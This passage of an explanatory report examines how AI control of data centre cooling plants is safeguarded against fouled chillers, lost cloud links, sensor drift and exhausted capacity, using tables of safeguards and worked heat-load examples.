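Gao and colleagues describe a test of current readings and give a temperature inside the facility as their example. That temperature may rise only after the cooling system is removing too little heat, so the test could trigger earlier if engineers also applied it to outdoor conditions and server load. For instance, if the highest wet-bulb temperature in the training data were 78°F, the controller could reject the AI's settings whenever the current reading exceeded 78°F, without relying on any prediction.

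### Machines that slowly lose performance

Luo and colleagues explain that scale and dirt clog heat exchangers, which reduces a chiller's capacity and efficiency over months to years. Cleaning restores the efficiency immediately.

When the plant loses cooling capacity but its sensors remain accurate, daily retraining can help. The networks learn that a chiller now needs more power, or that the cooling towers have to run harder, and the AI can choose settings that still keep the water cold enough. But these adjustments also make it easier to overlook how much capacity the plant has lost.

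| Safeguard | Information it uses | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty gate and cloud limits | Predictions from retrained networks | Keep the plant within its limits while it has enough capacity | Retraining documented for Trane; result inferred |
| Acceptance tests at the plant | Proposed settings and current readings | Pass, because temperatures and flows remain normal | Tests documented in the patent filing; result inferred |
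| Failover for broken equipment | A machine's failure signal | Acts if a machine fails, but not while its performance slowly declines | Trigger documented in the patent filing; gap inferred |
| Operators | Power use compared with earlier periods of similar load and weather | Can order cleaning before the plant needs the lost capacity | Inferred |

Suppose three chillers can each remove 1,000 kW of heat when clean, but each has lost 10% of that capacity. On a mild day with 1,500 kW of heat to remove, the loss doesn't affect the water temperature. On a hot day with 2,500 kW, it cuts the spare capacity from 500 kW to 200 kW.

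An AI that minimises energy use has no reason to preserve spare capacity unless its limits require it to. Gao and colleagues mention machine health and thermal margin among other possible goals for such a system, but the 2018 announcement mentions only energy as a goal.

### A lost cloud connection

Losing the connection is the easiest of the four faults to detect, because the local controller only has to notice that messages have stopped.

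| Safeguard | Information it uses | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant communication | Missing settings or a missing heartbeat | Reveals the loss once a set time has passed | Link announced by Google; time limit documented in the patent filing |
| Failover | The expired time limit | Returns the plant to its default controls and may turn off machine-learning mode | Documented in the patent filing |
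| Backup rules | Sensors at the plant | Run the cooling without the cloud | Rules announced by Google; independence from the cloud inferred |
| Operators | An alarm or display | Can switch to the rules before the time limit expires | Override announced by Google; alarm inferred |

Running on the last setpoints until the time limit expires is usually safe for a few minutes, though less so if the load has just jumped.

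The bigger danger is a fault that cuts the connection and also damages the cooling. According to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), motors connected directly to the grid typically drive chiller compressors and cooling-tower fans, and automatic protection switches them off when the voltage drops too far. A voltage dip could therefore stop the chillers and knock out the network equipment at the same time, so the rules would take over a plant whose chillers were already off.

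A fault in the cloud could also affect several sites at once if they shared the same software. If the service failed, the sites would all return to their own control rules, which is manageable if those rules work. A faulty update that kept sending plausible settings would be worse, because every site could receive the same kind of mistake.

### How a plant can survive a fault that no check finds

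A missed fault doesn't necessarily overheat the servers, because large amounts of water warm slowly. This gives the AI, the rules and the operators time to respond. For example, a 50,000-gallon loop needs about 370 kilowatt-hours of heat to warm by 3°F. If a bad setting leaves the cooling 200 kW short, the loop takes nearly two hours to warm that much, and the AI makes about 22 decisions in that time.

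The available time varies greatly between buildings. Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, says trends such as dense computing, warmer supply temperatures and closely sized cooling equipment can make a data centre heat up faster. According to TechTarget, staff in a high-density room may have less than a minute to set up portable fans after a complete loss of cooling. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* explains that a tank of chilled water can slow the warming while the chillers restart.

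Computer chips also protect themselves from overheating by slowing down. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives the example of an NVIDIA V100, which starts to slow down at about 85°C, and cites measurements of 50 to 72°C for air-cooled AI chips at work. The error in the plant's pipe sensor would not affect this protection, which responds to the chip's own temperature. If water that is 2°F too warm makes the chips about 1°C hotter, they are still well below the temperature at which they slow down.

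However, a chip that slows down to protect itself does less work, and a chiller that shuts off during a voltage dip to protect its motor stops providing cooling.

Conservative limits leave more room for error. If the servers are harmed only when the water reaches 55°F, a 45°F limit leaves a 10°F margin, and a 2°F sensor error uses up a fifth of it. Gamble and Gao's narrower operating range could help in the same way, especially if it caps the chillers' setpoints.

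Daily retraining lets the networks adapt when the equipment changes, but it also makes them learn from wrong readings when a sensor drifts. Going back to the rules might correct the water temperature even if no one has diagnosed the faulty sensor. If the rules set the chiller to 42°F and the chiller's own sensor is accurate, the water returns to about 42°F whatever the pipe sensor reads.

That only works if the rules still suit the plant. The Trane team used the rules every other day, so a serious fault in them would probably have shown up. Peter Pellerzi, the engineer on Google's podcast, describes tests in which staff actually switch equipment off, but he doesn't say whether those tests include AI control of cooling.

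Saad Saoud's simulation gives some support to the view that sensor errors often do little harm. It covered 20 zones for 30 days, with a controller that increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. With normal sensor drift, the controller's decision differed 2.6% of the time from that of a controller given the true level. With eight times as much drift, it differed 7% of the time, but average air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

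Sensor faults would matter more in a cooling plant than they did in the simulation. The simulated sensors were as likely to drift up as down, so over-ventilated zones could offset under-ventilated ones in the averages. The controller also had limited influence, since carbon dioxide was above the threshold 48% of the time with no control and 41% of the time with perfect information. If an AI saved energy by running a plant close to a temperature limit, a sensor that read low would lead much more directly to warmer water.

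### When the rules have no cooling to spare

Switching to the rules changes the settings but doesn't add any machines. In the example with three chillers, suppose the AI has let the 50,000-gallon loop get 3°F too warm on the 2,500 kW day. If the rules run every chiller at full capacity, the time to recover depends on the cooling left over:

| State of the plant | Heat it can remove | Spare capacity | Time to cool the loop by 3°F |
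|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean chillers | 3,000 kW | 500 kW | About 45 minutes |
| Three chillers that have each lost 10% | 2,700 kW | 200 kW | Nearly two hours |
| Two of those chillers, after the third fails | 1,800 kW | None; 700 kW short | Never; it warms another 3°F in about half an hour |

In the last case, even a perfect failover cannot prevent overheating. Staff would have to reduce the computing load, as Google's engineers did during the 2022 London outage.

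Operators could switch to the rules earlier, before the AI's choices use up the reserve. They might end AI control whenever the load exceeds 85% of the plant's capacity, but they would need to know the current capacity. A load of 2,500 kW is 93% of what the fouled chillers can remove but only 83% of what three clean chillers can, so a limit based on the original rating would leave the AI in control.
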